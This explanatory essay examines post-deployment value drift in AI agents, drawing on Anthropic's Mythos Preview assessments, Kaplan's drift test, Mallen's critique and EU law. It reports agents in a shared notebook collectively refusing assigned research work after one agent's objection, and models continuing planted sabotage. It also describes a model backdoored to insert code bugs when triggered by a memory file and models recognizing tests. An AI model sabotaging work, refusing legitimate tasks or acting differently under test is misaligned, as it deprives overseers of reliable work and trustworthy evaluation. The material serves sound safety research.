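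Training that improves a model's usual behaviour doesn't necessarily make it less prone to drift. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure it had. But when an outside partner gave an early version a record of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, the model was more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to actively continue them. The sabotage in the record was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work. It does suggest that developers should test models separately on histories with and without earlier misbehaviour.

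Better training can also lead people to take more risks. Anthropic compares its model Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs. Because the model was more reliable, staff gave it more freedom and checked on it less often. Anthropic concluded that the model's overall risk was very low, but higher than that of earlier models. If a developer responds to better training by lengthening sessions and sharing memory among more agents, drift could become more common even though the model is less likely to go wrong on any given input.

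The lock analogy holds for some protections, but others depend on judging which systems to trust. Anthropic points out that agents that seldom misbehave can help supervise others, provided their failures are independent. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and each goes wrong one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both go wrong together one time in a million. If both read the same corrupted notes, they could go wrong together close to one time in 1,000. Giving the reviewer a separate memory would help, but people who assumed that all misalignment was already in the weights would not think of this as a safeguard.

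### What each safeguard changes

The table groups the main safeguards by the part of the process they act on.

| What it changes | Safeguards | How it reduces drift | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | Broader training, with tests to find the gaps | Makes the model less likely to go wrong on a given input | The model meets inputs that neither the training nor the tests covered |
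| Inputs | Limits on session length, reminders of the goal | Keeps the model out of contexts in which it tends to drift | The tendency remains and may reappear in other contexts |
| Persistent state | Resets, review of stored memories | Stops a bad note from affecting later sessions | The agent writes the note again, or has already acted on it |
| Spread | Limits on who can read and write to shared channels | Keeps one agent's fault from reaching many others | The same fault arises separately in many agents |
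| Detection | Repeated testing during deployment | Reveals a change early enough to correct it | The change is too small or too rare for the test |

Safeguards in one row can't always replace those in another. When OpenAI erased its agents' messages in July 2026, the agents soon wrote new ones, so better training would have been a more lasting fix. But in the invented case of the assistant with a contaminated memory, regularly wiping that memory made contamination rare without changing the assistant's weights.

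Limiting the channels that agents share can remove a reason to misbehave as well as the means. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents in the Hugging Face attack who reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. An agent that couldn't read about its peers would have needed another reason to continue. The foundation adds that it is unclear how strong this influence is.

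Memory review is the most promising protection in a case like Seth Herd's canteen agent. The agent's note about who counts as a person is a sentence in a file, so an operator could read it and decide whether to keep it. Retraining the model to resist every such reinterpretation would be much harder, and might prevent it from making ones that its developers would welcome.

### How much can a clean test rule out?

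Someone who thinks training will be enough needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions and finds no failures. If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

A model that fails in 0.03% of sessions has about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 test sessions without a failure. A clean test of that size therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million real sessions. The true rate could be far lower, perhaps zero, but the test can't show whether it is. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million sessions, the developer would need about 30 million clean test sessions, three times as many as in the deployment.

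The calculation is less favourable when assistants keep memory between sessions. Suppose the 10,000 sessions come from 100 copies of an assistant, each of which keeps its notes for 100 sessions. Because one session can influence the next, the developer has observed only 100 independent histories. If no copy drifted, the 95% bound on the share that would drift within 100 sessions is about 3%. A deployment of 10 million sessions would contain 100,000 such histories, and the bound would allow about 3,000 of them to drift. Each of those assistants could then misbehave in many sessions. The developer would also have no data on what happens after the hundredth session.

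The mathematics behind these bounds is correct, but the bounds hold only if conditions stay the same. A company might test an assistant with private notes and then connect it to notes that the whole office shares, or test it on short tasks and then leave it running for a month.

If a model recognizes a test, the test itself can be a change of conditions. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably recognize some of its tests, such as those with instructions to carry out a secret side task. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. But if it does, the developer learns how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, not how it behaves with users when the situation seems real.

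Researchers can look for this difference by changing the model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed the representations associated with recognizing a test in Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic also relied heavily on records of real work by its own staff, where there was no test to recognize.

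Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review that Mythos Preview had to pass before staff could use it widely as an agent. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the internal use that followed. Long tasks involving networked systems were hard to reproduce in a one-day review. IST concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the centre of efforts to control such models.

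The best example of a training remedy also depended on continued observation. Anthropic's engineers could design the new environments because people had seen the model misbehave in use, so better training could hardly have made that observation unnecessary.

### Testing for a change in disposition

Another difficulty with retesting a model during deployment is that its answers vary, so it will usually get slightly different scores on two tests even if it hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a way to tell a real change from this noise.

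Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate language model classified the replies, and Kaplan measured drift as the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions of a model.

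The method begins by comparing a version with itself. Each of 40 versions answered every question twice, and on the questions about resources and powers, only 2 of the 40 comparisons showed a difference at the usual 95% level. Chance alone would produce about that many. Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

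For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, this was about 3 percentage points on those questions with reasoning on. It was roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for a Llama model that doesn't reason this way. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

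The classifier doesn't have to be more capable than the model it judges. If it makes the same errors on both versions of the model, those errors cancel out in the comparison, though the comparison will miss a change that the classifier can't detect at all. This helps people keep checking a model that is more capable than the available judges.

To produce drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The comparison version had learned only from correct answers, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The results for Qwen depended heavily on how it was run. These figures show the drop in aligned answers about resources and powers, in percentage points:

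| Share of harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers when it was off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often an unfinished train of thought, hid most of the drift. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a change that every test had missed. The fault was arguably already in the fine-tuned weights, as the latent-misalignment view holds, but the operator would still need a safeguard when the setting changed.

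Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the context of the original Qwen, written as though the model had given the answers itself. Its answers about resources and powers didn't shift detectably, and it gave no harmful medical advice. It ran out of room to finish its reasoning more often, leaving 55 of 790 test items unanswered, compared with none after correct examples. Fine-tuning on harmful material thus changed the model's choices, while putting such material in the context had no detectable effect on them. However, fine-tuning used 60 times as many examples, and Kaplan ran the context test only with reasoning on.

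These were small models that Kaplan had changed deliberately, and the test did not cover shared memory or months of ordinary use. Its questions were also easy to recognize as tests, though answers to the most test-like questions did not drift any less. Most importantly, the test detects broad shifts, not rare failures. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Such testing could not realistically detect a fault that appears once in a million sessions, so repeated testing works best alongside limits on how far a rare fault can spread.

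### Mythos Preview and its propensities at release

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows how a developer can use the latent-misalignment view. It lists five possible sources of misalignment. Training might directly reward bad behaviour, or reward a narrow fault that generalizes into a worse one. Bad patterns from pretraining might survive, or the model might generalize wrongly from data whose individual pieces looked harmless. Finally, the model might hide its real aims during training. All five are ways that training could produce a misaligned model, so all begin before release.

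The assessment does allow for faults that appear only in some circumstances. Anthropic calls misalignment coherent if bad aims influence most of what a model does, even when its behaviour looks normal. It calls misalignment context-dependent if only certain inputs bring it out and the model is otherwise genuinely safe. These are the ends of a spectrum, and Anthropic suggests placing a model on it by the fraction of possible inputs that lead to misaligned computation.

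Anthropic thinks coherent misalignment is generally more dangerous than context-dependent misalignment. A model that has bad aims nearly all the time is more likely to have them when a good opportunity arises, and it can take small steps now to prepare for larger ones later. Coherent misalignment is also easier to find, because more inputs reveal it. An audit may easily miss context-dependent misalignment, but Anthropic expects it to be less strategic and less harmful, at least at current capability levels.

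The proposed measure doesn't account for how often a deployment supplies the dangerous inputs. If one input in a billion brings out a fault, the fault will seem negligible, but an agent that saves that input to its memory may read it every day. Anthropic recognizes a version of this problem, saying that a context-dependent fault could lead to coordinated action if the resulting behaviour gave the model significant control over later inputs, or if the same triggers were present in many contexts. Persistent memory and shared notes can give a model that control and can also carry the same triggers into many contexts.

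In a recent test of its auditing, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs and flaws into code only once it had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, though audits had found the planted misalignment in all earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and separate tools flagged the data used to train the model. The company adds that its real internal work didn't create the triggering conditions, so a model like this would cause harm only if that work changed, perhaps with the introduction of a new tool.

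This model fits the latent-misalignment view almost perfectly, because its trainers had given it the bad behaviour before the audit and the memory file only triggered it. Yet if an operator had given the model a new memory file for each context, it would never have reached the condition for sabotage. Limiting persistent state is one of the simplest safeguards against drift, and it would have worked even in the case where the latent-misalignment view is most clearly right about the cause.

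Apart from the known recklessness, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview found no tendencies that would significantly increase the risk. Anthropic's overall conclusion relies on three possible explanations: the model had no other dangerous tendencies, it hid them, or the assessment didn't bring them out. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to have hidden anything, because it was poor at keeping secrets. Anthropic also thought the assessment might have missed some tendencies, but that this was less likely than there being none. It attributed the remaining risk mainly to changes in how staff used the model.

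The list can cover value drift, because a susceptibility to acquiring bad aims would count as a tendency the assessment had missed. But to estimate how much harm that susceptibility might do, Anthropic would need to know what the model is like at release and what its memories and fellow agents will be like later. The report says Anthropic is likely to repeat its analysis for new training runs that could change the result. A large change in memory or in the connections between agents would be an equally good reason to repeat it.

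### Mallen's criticism

Mallen responded to this assessment in a May 2026 post for Redwood Research and largely agreed with its discussion of how misalignment might spread. Anthropic argues there that copies of Mythos Preview communicate mostly through text that people and automated systems can read, so somebody would probably notice if a large amount of unusual material reached hundreds of copies over a few days. The first attempt to spread it might also fail and alert people to the danger.

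Mallen objected that this discussion had little influence on the rest of the assessment. The sections that reached overall conclusions didn't mention it and treated the model's motivations at release as representative of those throughout deployment. Mallen proposed that Anthropic list the spread between copies as a separate route to harm and assess how stable the model's motivations would be during use.

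Mallen's most important point for the redundancy argument is that a model with a dangerous long-term aim at release must have been able to hide it through most of its training and testing, while a model that acquires the aim later doesn't need that ability. Evidence that a model is bad at keeping secrets during testing is therefore much better evidence against a dangerous aim at release than against one acquired later. For this reason, Mallen thinks the spread of such aims during deployment is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

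The later model would still have to spread its aim without people stopping it. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview usually lacked the care and strategic skill for this, and Mallen largely agreed. But Mallen expected future models to improve at long-term planning, so Anthropic would need a new argument. Pointing out that earlier models had never spread misalignment would not be enough, because a more capable model might succeed at something its predecessors never tried. Misaligned AIs might also wait for a good opportunity, so there might be no clumsy attempts beforehand to serve as a warning.

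Mallen found even less in other companies' reports. Those on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't explicitly discuss spread during deployment. Meta's report on Muse Spark did better at combining its evidence into an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk, but it didn't mention spread either.

### Later risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers newer models, including Mythos 5 and an unnamed model for internal use only. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which should show up during training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which might not. One of its main claims is that the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. The report lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

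The August report lists eight routes to serious harm, up from six in the April assessment. The two additions concern a model undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic did not adopt Mallen's proposal to add spread between copies as a route. Anthropic also still argues partly from experience with earlier models, an argument Mallen had expected to weaken as capabilities grew.

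In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks the claim about context-dependent misalignment is probably true, but that the arguments for it are weak and rest mostly on past experience. Thezvi also doubts that such misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. It might emerge when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has enough influence to gain a lot by acting.

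The August report defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a particular context. "Latent" here means that the misalignment may be unobservable, not that it was present at release. By this definition, an agent could give a misaligned answer in March whether or not its weights already contained the bad goal in January. However, the definition excludes honest mistakes, and thezvi reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model might carelessly set up other agents and so cause misalignment in them without being misaligned itself. The resulting system would have gone wrong after release, even though the original model had no bad aim.

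Anthropic also reported a case from its own work in which one agent's refusal spread to others. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, researchers had assigned a group of agents to find training data that might cause misalignment without attracting human reviewers' attention. One agent wrote in the group's shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety oversight, and others then joined it in refusing to do the work. A human supervisor discovered this three days later, after noticing slow progress.

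Many people would sympathize with that agent's objection, and all the agents may already have been inclined to share it. Still, one agent's note changed what the others did. Anthropic called the episode concerning because such a pattern could cause more serious problems if it became widespread. The episode makes it harder to argue that nothing like spread has happened in Anthropic's deployments. Limits on the notebook might have contained the refusal, but they would also have made it harder for the agents to share their work.

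In its Risk Report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents, not drift. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes later reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but had no separate evidence about how its models change over long use.

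### Learning after sale in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has special provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's rules, after any substantial modification. Changes through learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment, but an unplanned change in the system's values would not qualify for this exemption. Neither article specifies whether an agent with fixed weights that only adds notes to its memory "continues to learn". These obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI built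 into regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.
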